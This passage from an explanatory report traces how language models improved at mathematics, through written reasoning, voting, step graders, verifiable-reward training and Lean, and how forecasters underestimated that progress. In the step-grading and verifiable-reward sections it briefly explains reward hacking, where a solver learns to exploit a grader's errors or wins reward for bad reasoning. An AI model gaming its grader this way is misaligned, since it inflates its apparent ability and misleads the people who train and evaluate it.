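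It's less clear which text helped. Research papers made up almost half of Minerva's training mixture. But *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that training two smaller models on papers alone brought no notable improvement. Training on computer code and then mathematics worked slightly better than training on general text and then mathematics.

### Written reasoning and voting

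Models also began to write out their reasoning. At first this took only a different prompt, with a few problems and worked solutions for the model to imitate. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asking how many cars are in a car park if there are 3 and 2 more arrive. The model writes that there are 3 cars, that 2 more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5, rather than just answering "5".

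With eight worked examples in its prompt, PaLM solved 56.5% of a set of grade-school word problems. A version of GPT-3 trained on 7,500 such problems had reached only 35%, or 55% when a second model chose its best answers. Worked examples helped smaller models much less. With the same kind of prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters scored 17.1%, and one with 20 billion scored 4.1%. That may be why "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found in 2021 that writing out a solution made models less accurate. A model that makes a mistake every few lines will make more of them in a longer solution.

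A model that picks its words with some randomness can reason differently on each attempt, so written reasoning also made it useful to take the most common answer from many attempts, as Google did with Minerva.

Taking the most common answer can work even when the model is usually wrong, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. If a model correctly answers 7 to the problem about Tom's marbles 30% of the time, then 7 gets about 12 votes in 40 attempts. If no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, none gets more than about 4 votes, and 7 wins. But if 35% of attempts leave out the pair of yellow marbles and give 6, then 6 gets about 14 votes and wins, and more attempts only make that wrong result more certain.

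Wang and colleagues found that a vote among 40 attempts raised PaLM's score on the word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The 20-billion-parameter model gained only about three points. Voting doesn't change the model itself, and it works only when a computer can tell whether two answers match. Two correct proofs of a theorem may have hardly a sentence in common, so a computer can't count votes for them this way.

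### Grading each step

Voting on final answers ignores the working behind them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a second model to grade that working. They paid people to label each line of a solution as correct, incorrect or unclear. One of their problems is about a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. If the numerator is x, then 5x = 2(3x − 7), so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. If a solution reached 5x = 6x − 14 but then concluded that x = 7, the labels would mark the earlier lines as correct and show that the error was in the last step.

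The team collected 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions. They made each label more useful by choosing solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high rating from their current grader, which must have misjudged at least one line.

The finished grader estimated the chance that each step was correct and multiplied the estimates, so one bad step could give a whole solution a low score. For example, if it gave nine steps a 98% chance each and a tenth step 20%, the solution would score 0.98⁹ × 0.2, or about 17%. The solver, a version of GPT-4, wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the grader picked the one with the highest score. This gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, more than choosing the most common answer or using a grader trained only on final answers. The labelled solutions included some for 4,500 of MATH's own test problems, which is why the forecasting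 rules for June 2023 excluded the result.

However, memorised test problems can't be the whole explanation. The team also tested the model on 84 problems from American high-school contests, published after its training text was collected. When choosing among 100 solutions to each problem, the step grader picked a correct one 53.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% for voting.

Step grading had two drawbacks. It needed a lot of human labour, because a computer could check a final answer but had no simple way to check a step. The grader was also itself a model that made mistakes. OpenAI used the grader only to choose among finished solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that if developers instead train the solver to score well with the grader, the solver can learn to exploit the grader's errors and raise its score without reasoning better.

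### Learning from checked answers

Researchers then went back to final answers and used them to train models, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The reward is verifiable if a computer can calculate the score by a fixed rule, such as 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.

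DeepSeekMath introduced a simple way of turning such scores into training. The model answers the same problem several times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely. The size of the push is

push = (score − group average) ÷ spread of the group's scores,

where the spread is the standard deviation. DeepSeek originally took the scores from a trained grader. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the version with an exact check, which suits the marble problem. Suppose that a model makes four attempts:

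| Attempt | Answer | Score | Score − average | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts both cases | 7 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Forgets the two yellows | 6 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Treats the yellows as different marbles | 15 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Forgets the two yellows | 6 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The training update applies to the whole attempt, including the working, so the model also becomes a little more likely to split a count into cases on future problems. Nobody has to show the model a good solution or explain what was wrong with the failed attempts.

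If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Trainers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and they need harder ones as it improves.

The first gains were modest, with DeepSeek's small model going from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. A year later, the company used the approach on a much larger scale. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning without worked solutions to copy, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, and to 86.7% with voting. During training, the model's working became longer, and it began to re-examine its steps and try other approaches without being told to. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, scored 79.8%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company's earlier general model had scored 39.2%, and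 a version of OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%.

The check can also reward bad reasoning. Tom has six marbles, so an attempt that just added one to the number of marbles would also get 7 and receive full marks. Over many problems, a rule like that earns little reward because it usually gives wrong answers. But subtler errors that rarely change the final number can persist, and a proof may have no final number to check.

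### What changed in 2025 and 2026

One change was that models worked on each problem for longer. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that o1 thought for seconds and the company's 2025 olympiad model for hours. His colleague Alexander Wei estimated that the best humans need about one minute for a MATH problem, ten for an AIME problem and a hundred for an IMO problem. Google DeepMind's system also explored several solutions in parallel and combined them before answering.

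The companies also had to train models to write proofs, which have no single answer to match. Wei said this meant going beyond clear-cut verifiable rewards. Google DeepMind said it had used new reinforcement learning methods with theorem-proving data. Neither explained at the time how it had graded proofs in ordinary language during training. Experts can take hours to mark one, which is far too slow for millions of attempts. A language model can mark a proof in moments, but the solver may again learn to write proofs that convince the grader but are wrong.

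Lean avoids that problem. If a model writes its proof in Lean, the reward can be 1 when Lean accepts it as a proof of the given statement and 0 when it doesn't, so confident wording makes no difference. Google DeepMind had trained AlphaProof this way for the 2024 IMO by having it try to prove or disprove millions of problems. The training continued during the contest, on variations of the contest problems that AlphaProof had generated itself.

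The main difficulty with using Lean is that a person or another model has to translate the problem into it. If the translation is wrong, the model is rewarded for proving the wrong thing. The model also gets no reward for a good idea in an unfinished proof. Researchers have started to combine the approaches by training step graders with formal checking tools instead of human labels, according to work cited in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). This avoids much of the labour that went into OpenAI's 800,000 labels.

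An automatic judge also makes it worthwhile to run huge numbers of attempts. With a reliable checker, a single success is enough, whereas taking a majority vote works only if the right answer is the most common one. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 5,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. In practice, the attempts aren't independent because copies of the same model tend to miss the same ideas, which is a reason to give them different approaches to try.

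Agents can also divide the work. A long proof consists of smaller results, called lemmas, and once Lean has verified a lemma, other agents can use it without having to trust or read its proof. If all 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project ran for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of continuous work in total.

### Why mathematics suits these methods

Nearly all of these methods depend on results that are easy to check, whether a final number or a Lean proof. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues expected answers to be harder to check in more complex fields. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that when an agent carries out a long task, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and a trainer has to estimate this from the eventual outcome. Parts of mathematics are also hard to check, because no program can determine whether a new definition is fruitful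 or a theorem is worth proving.

Practice problems are also practically unlimited. Patil and colleagues built a generator that can make algebra problems harder in nine ways, such as adding steps or using longer numbers, and another program works out the answers. They can get a harder set by changing one number in the settings. They also cite a project that used language models to generate two million new questions with answers from a collection of examples. Good research problems are harder to produce in bulk, but a model can learn a great deal before it needs them.

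A model can also practise mathematics without waiting for physical experiments. DeepSeekMath's training used about 144,000 questions with 64 attempts at each, or about 9.2 million attempts in one pass. A computer can produce and mark that many in a reasonable time. If each attempt took a week in a laboratory, they would take about 177,000 years one after another, and running them in parallel would require an enormous number of laboratories.

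Finally, a failed attempt in mathematics uses only computing time. In the marble example, three of the four attempts were wrong, and the model learned from the contrast with the correct one. An accountant who filed three wrong tax returns for every correct one to find out which method worked would soon lose their clients. Developers can let a model practise on past or simulated cases instead, but then it learns whatever the simulation rewards, including behaviour rewarded by mistake.

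## What did forecasters expect, and how wrong were they?

Several groups made numerical forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics, so claim 2 doesn't have to rely on people's memories of what they expected. Most of the groups guessed too low, some by a very wide margin. Their record on other subjects is more mixed, and some later forecasts were quite accurate.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021, the best language model solved 6.9% of the problems in the MATH dataset. That month Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released the dataset, set up a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They also gave probabilities for higher and lower scores, so Steinhardt could check whether they had been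 overconfident.

The forecasters' combined prediction for the MATH score in June 2022 was 12.7%. They considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. Google's Minerva scored 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects, where they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

Both results were outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. If the intervals had been right and the four benchmarks independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been only about 5%. MATH and MMLU aren't independent, because better language models score higher on both, so the true chance was somewhat higher.

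On the third benchmark, recognising actions in videos, results were slightly better than predicted (75.3% against 73.0%). The fourth measures whether an image classifier still works after someone has subtly altered the pictures to fool it, and the best system scored 66.6%, below the 70.4% forecasters had expected. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI was becoming capable faster than it was becoming reliable.

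Google published Minerva's score on the day the forecasts came due. If it had waited a day, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. But the forecasts for later years were also much too low. Forecasters predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, while AI systems reached 69.6% by June 2023 and 94.8% by September 2024.

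Steinhardt thought these forecasts were too high. He wrote in 2021 that he would be "super-impressed" by a score of 80%, and that reaching it by 2028, as the predicted trend implied, seemed "wild". He suspects that most machine learning researchers would have guessed even lower, but hardly any of them registered a forecast, so nobody can check. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

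### Were the forecasters careless?

The forecasters had little financial reason to try hard. Each benchmark's $5,000 prize pool was spread over four years and 60 to 70 people, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter, so some may have looked more confident than they were.

Eli Lifland, who ranked first on a rival forecasting platform, took part and published his predictions. He was even more sceptical than the crowd about MATH. The software limited how wide a range he could enter, but he hadn't used the maximum width on that question. He later put a 90% chance on the result having been above his 95th percentile even if he could have drawn any distribution, meaning he would still have given a score that high less than a 5% chance. He thought the limits mattered more for MMLU, where there was perhaps a 40% chance that better software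 would have brought the result inside his interval.

Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was around the group's 75th percentile for 2026, meaning they gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score that high. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's may not be fully independent. Still, the group was well paid and could enter any distribution without software problems, and it too underestimated progress.

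### A better second round

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result was at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower, and the MMLU result was at his 66th. Both were well within the range he expected. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, did about as well.

The Hypermind forecasters also did reasonably well on MATH this time, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt had said in advance that this seemed too low, because combining two existing models would already give about 74.2%.

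For his own forecasts, he listed specific ways in which models might improve, such as greater size or better written reasoning, and estimated how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened, although he had expected only some of them to. He forgot that larger models would also learn from more data. He considers his reasoning good but not great, and two questions are not many to judge it by.

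By July 2022, forecasters also knew about Minerva. Only the 2021 forecasts tested whether people could predict the jump from 6.9% to 50%, which is harder than predicting that a score of 50% will keep rising.

### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, generalists whose past forecasts had scored well for accuracy. They all made forecasts, tried to persuade those who disagreed, and then revised their numbers.

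By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
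| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better on every line. Even so, they thought the odds against an IMO gold were more than ten to one.

The superforecasters' original forecasts were further off than their revised ones. They had been 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be at most 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they entered those forecasts, and they had evidently not taken it into account. At least one participant later cited the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

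The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so low expectations of technology in general can't explain these errors. For example, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple program that assumed current trends would continue.

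### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, argued about how suddenly AI would advance. They each estimated the probability that an AI would win gold under contest conditions at one of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

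Yudkowsky was closer, but his 16% still put the odds at about five to one against a gold medal. Christiano worked out in advance how much credit each of them should get. Yudkowsky had given the gold twice the probability, so someone who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, going by this question alone. If no AI had won gold, that person should have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92 ÷ 0.84). Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the olympiad, so it would be reasonable to draw less from the result.

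Christiano also gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of those four contests, and none did. Google's and OpenAI's systems both failed on the last problem in 2025. AlphaProof solved a very hard problem in 2024, but that doesn't count, because AlphaProof had no time limit and Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem picked a different one, which AlphaProof failed to solve.

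Some people expected more than either of them. Soon after Christiano published the terms, someone opened a market for the question on Manifold, a play-money betting site. One early trader reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%. These figures are weak evidence of what people believed, because bets wouldn't pay out for years and traders had little reason to correct the price.

Metaculus users shortened their timelines gradually. In 2021 Metaculus asked when an open-source AI would win IMO gold, and after Minerva's result in 2022 the forecast moved from about ten years away to about seven. By October 2024 the median forecast was July 2026, and by February 2025 it was April 2026. Google's and OpenAI's systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. They weren't open source, so they didn't settle the question as written, but by then forecasters were clearly expecting a gold in 2025 or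 2026.

Lifland had also revised his forecast after Minerva. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), he moved his median date for an IMO gold from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years too late.

### Forecasts that were close or too high

Planned Obsolescence describes machine learning researchers' forecasts in a 2016 survey as reasonably well calibrated. Progress was faster than they expected in language and slower in games and robotics. Respondents to a repeat of the survey in mid-2022 did worse. They thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it a few months later.

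Forecasters on Metaculus may even have expected too much AI progress at first. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites a July 2021 review of 64 AI questions with known answers, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of this.

The best evidence that people can forecast benchmarks comes from a survey about 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the predictions of 421 people with what happened by the end of the year:

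| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
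| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The forecasters thought companies might not want to publish high scores on Cybench, because these would draw attention to their models' ability to hack. They expected companies to work hard on SWE-bench, which often came first in the companies' announcements.

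The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck, because two opposite errors nearly cancelled out. While people were filling in the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The reviewer had expected a score clearly above 50%.

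These 421 people were also not typical. Most had found the survey through the social media posts or newsletter of AI Digest, the group that ran it, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their success doesn't mean that the superforecasters of 2022 would have done as well. But respondents who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks, though not by a statistically significant margin, so extreme optimism doesn't explain the group's success.

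### What people expected for 2026

By August 2025, forecasters knew about the IMO gold medals. That month, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts gave median probabilities of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

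OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof about a year later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, followed in November 2026.

However, the LEAP question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so a proof from September 2026 can't count before September 2028. The low probabilities for 2027 were therefore sensible whatever the forecasters thought of AI. Reynolds interviews one forecaster, Dan Mayland, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040.

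The estimates for 2040 are more revealing, because a two-year wait hardly matters over fifteen years. The median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would not have substantially helped with any of the problems by then. A quarter of the experts put that chance at 70% or more. Many of the doubters wrote that such problems require "deep conceptual breakthroughs", or that AI would need an entirely new design.

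Mayland was more optimistic mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, and a rival company published a solution 20 months after his statement. LEAP's sceptics could cite the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis's forecast was much closer, though he had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic.

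In 2024 Metaculus posted a stricter question, which asked when an AI would solve a Millennium Problem on its own and have the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, but only 17 people had taken part. This forecast would be hard to score now because people dispute how much the human mathematicians contributed.

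### Money, jobs and public opinion

Forecasters in the 2025 survey were most wrong about revenue. Even those who expected very fast progress in AI predicted about half the three companies' actual revenue. This was partly because the survey gave an old figure for OpenAI. With up-to-date figures, the starting point would have been about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion. It grew about 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion.

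Participants in the 2022 tournament may have made a similar mistake about spending. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters and experts both predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. In 2023 the blog called this a massive underestimate and predicted a $1 billion run by 2025. The experts initially gave higher estimates but lowered them after talking to the superforecasters.

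Respondents overestimated public concern, however. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Some of those who guessed much higher had expected AI to disrupt the job market in 2025 and alarm people.

AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, and public worry about technology grew more slowly than they expected. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but they may be using it alongside their staff rather than in place of them. Employment forecasts would be more useful, but most can't be scored yet. The tournament's question about how many people in rich countries will be in the labour force, for example, is about 2030.

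### Why the forecasts missed

In 2021 a forecast of 12.7% on MATH probably felt bold, because it meant nearly doubling the best score in under a year. Hypermind also showed participants the current score, and one participant suspected that this lowered the guesses of people who knew little about the subject. Forecasters could have seen much faster progress on other language benchmarks. On Lambada, for example, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. Lifland lists overlooking this progress among his mistakes. He also underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find after GPT-3 drew so many of them to language models.

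A low score can also hide how close a model is to a high one. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 11% of such problems (0.8¹⁰). If it improves to 95% per step, it will solve about 60%. A moderate improvement in reliability at each step can therefore look like a sudden jump to anyone who tracks only the final score.

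Other forecasters judged the difficulty of a problem by how hard people find it. Mayland tried to avoid this when considering the Millennium Problems because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do well at things people find difficult and badly at things people find easy. Christiano had run into the same issue with the IMO. He raised his estimate for a gold medal after looking at past papers, because a computer can solve some problems that require ingenuity from a student by doing long, mechanical algebra. A former contestant noted that in 2015 a program specialised in such methods might have scored 35 points without making any progress on the hardest problem. Christiano was right to worry about his estimate but not for that reason, since the systems that won gold in 2025 were general language models writing ordinary proofs.

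Forecasters also had to imagine methods that nobody had yet applied to the test. The only MATH scores available in 2021 came from models that were not given worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to imitate and did not choose answers by voting among many attempts. Minerva did both and was trained on far more mathematical text. Forecasters could not have predicted these changes by extending the trend in model size, and Christiano noted that in theorem proving there was hardly a trend to extend. Steinhardt's list of possible improvements worked better, although one lesson he drew was to leave room for "other".

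Leaving room for the unknown means giving some probability to results that seem absurd. Christiano had written that an AI winning gold would be evidence that his "error bars are too narrow" in general. Lifland found the same fault in his own record on Metaculus. His answers to yes-or-no questions were well calibrated, but when he predicted numbers, too many results landed in ranges he had almost ruled out. His remedy is to mix a little of a very wide distribution into every forecast. For example, someone in 2021 who was sure that the MATH score would be between 5% and 20% could have kept 90% of their probability there and spread the other 10% evenly from 0 to 100%. They would then have given a 5% chance to a score above 50%.

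By 2025 people were better at this, at least for benchmarks. Some respondents to that year's survey gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of those ranges did, depending on the benchmark. For the companies' revenue, only 58% did.

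## What can be inferred from a jump in mathematical ability?

Most forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics, so they had reason to revise their views, but it is less clear which ones. The gold medals of 2025 could be a sign that AI is improving quickly at everything, or only at subjects where a computer can mark the answers. Accountants, for example, have much more reason to worry if AI is improving at everything.

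### Updating on a gold medal

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how far a result should change someone's mind. You take each explanation, multiply its probability before the result by the chance it gave of that result, and rescale the products so that they add up to 100%. Suppose that in 2021 someone considered three possibilities, with these purely illustrative numbers:

| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of an AI winning IMO gold by 2025 | Product | Belief after |
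|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves fast everywhere | 20% | 50% | 0.100 | 36% |
| AI improves fast only where answers can be checked | 30% | 50% | 0.150 | 55% |
| AI improves slowly everywhere | 50% | 5% | 0.025 | 9% |

The products add up to 0.275, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column.

After the medal, this person should nearly rule out slow progress. The probability they assign to fast progress everywhere nearly doubles, but only because slow progress has become much less likely. The odds between fast progress everywhere and fast progress only on checkable work are still 2 to 3, because the medal was equally likely under both hypotheses.

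More mathematical results won't help them decide whether AI progress is fast everywhere or only on checkable work. Suppose they also gave the Riemann proof a 10% chance if either kind of fast progress was happening, and a 0.1% chance if progress was slow. After the proof, the probability of slow progress would drop to about 0.1%, leaving roughly 40% for fast progress everywhere and 60% for fast progress only on checkable work. Those two probabilities would stay about the same even if AI solved every remaining Millennium Problem.

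This person needs a result from outside mathematics to shift those odds. Suppose experts ask an AI for something a computer can't mark, such as a good plan for a research project. The AI might have a 40% chance of succeeding if progress is fast everywhere, 10% if progress is fast only on checkable work, and 5% if progress is slow. A success would then raise the probability of fast progress everywhere from 36%, where it stood after the gold medal, to 71%, and a failure would lower it to 27%.

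All these numbers are debatable, and changing some of them changes the result a lot. The systems that won gold were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which no simple program can mark. If that made the medal more likely under fast progress everywhere, say 60% against 40%, the odds would move from 2:3 to even. But olympiad problems may be easier for computers than for students, in which case a medal could have come even with slow progress. If the chance of a medal under slow progress were 25% instead of 5%, slow progress would still have a probability of 33%.

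Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress had not sped up on a fourth, WeirdML V2, though that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models for comparison. These results are what you would expect if AI were improving fast only on work that is easy to check, but they are weak evidence for that because Epoch AI had no comparable measure of work that is hard to check.

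### How a steady gain can look like a jump

One reason forecasters missed the rise in MATH scores was that small gains in reliability at each step compound over a whole solution. The longer the solution, the stronger the effect. If one error ruins a 100-step solution, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of such problems, and at 99.9% it will solve 90%. The table shows what happens if the error rate keeps halving:

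| Chance of an error at each step | 10-step problems solved | 100-step problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 66% | 2% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 98% | 78% |

If each row is a year, the model improves at the same rate throughout. Testing it only on 100-step problems would still show almost no progress for two years and then a sharp rise, while testing it on 10-step problems would show progress slowing over the same years.

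Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. An extra point on a benchmark can be a tiny improvement or an enormous one, whereas an extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any starting temperature.

People on both sides can use this arithmetic. If AI is steadily becoming more reliable at legal or medical work, scores that are still low there may be about to shoot up as they did in mathematics. But the calculation assumes that the model can do every step at least most of the time. If one step needs an idea that the model never has, it will fail every time, however reliable it is at the rest. (Models can also beat the formula, by rereading their work and correcting mistakes.)

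### The 2025 olympiad as a test

Greg Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the gold medals mostly reflected a gain in reliability. He used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five problems that the AI systems solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they failed at 50. Since 2000, only one other olympiad had as many problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems were rated 50. The contest therefore had no problems between 25 and 50, the range where new abilities would have shown up.

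AI could already solve problems like the easier five. In May 2025, Google announced that an earlier version of Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, solved the IMO problem rated 25 and got substantial partial credit on both problems rated 15. It had four tries, and for each it chose the best of 32 attempts.

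Burnham also read the proofs. The problem about "sunny" lines has a neat solution. The points form a triangle, and if n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side. That line isn't sunny, so removing it leaves the same problem for n − 1. Repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3, which you can check by hand. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence. Google's and OpenAI's systems needed paragraphs of algebra, which Burnham attributes to their poor spatial intuition.

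The problem the AI systems failed is easy to state. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that exactly one square in every row and every column stays uncovered. The answer is 2,112, well below the obvious guess of 4,048. No AI system found that number, let alone proved that fewer tiles wouldn't be enough.

So the medal, though big news to people whose picture of AI dated from 2021, was little news to anyone who had followed it until May 2025. Burnham was still impressed that the systems' five proofs had no logical gaps, since they had a single submission per problem and no program could have checked the proofs for them. He thinks this matters for any work where results are hard to verify but experts can recognize a good one.

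The 2025 contest left open whether AI had simply become more reliable on routine steps. After the results of 2026, that can no longer be the whole explanation. In July, AI systems from RedNote and Huawei solved every problem on that year's paper, including the hardest, and by November AI had helped to prove statements that no mathematician had managed to prove. But a computer checked the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, so they don't show whether AI is progressing quickly at all kinds of work or only at work that can be checked. Burnham's five modest proofs in ordinary language may be more interesting evidence on that question.

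### From minutes to a working week

The time a person needs for a task might show how fast AI is improving, if scores can't. Alexander Wei estimated this time for problems from MATH, the AIME and the IMO, as well as for a grade-school word problem, which he put at 0.1 minutes. His estimate of 100 minutes for an IMO problem is plausible, since contestants get 270 minutes for three problems.

Each step on the scale is ten times as long as the one before. The next three would be 1,000 minutes (about two working days), 10,000 minutes (about a month of full-time work) and 100,000 minutes (most of a working year). However, AI has not moved up the scale at an even pace, since OpenAI's o1 did well on MATH and the AIME at the same time. The Riemann hypothesis also cannot be placed on the scale, because nobody knows how long an expert would need for a problem that experts have failed to solve since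 1859.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a more careful measure for software, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR paid people to do a set of tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and gave them up to eight hours. It set each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person one hour and another person four hours counted as two hours long. It then gave the same tasks to 12 models released from 2019 to 2025.

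GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 minutes and o3 nearly two hours, a doubling about every seven months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out on the day of the Riemann proof. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

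If the horizon is 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, in mid-2028. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, that would take until early 2030. People widely share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicts that growth in the horizon will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget, because developers can then no longer increase its share so quickly.

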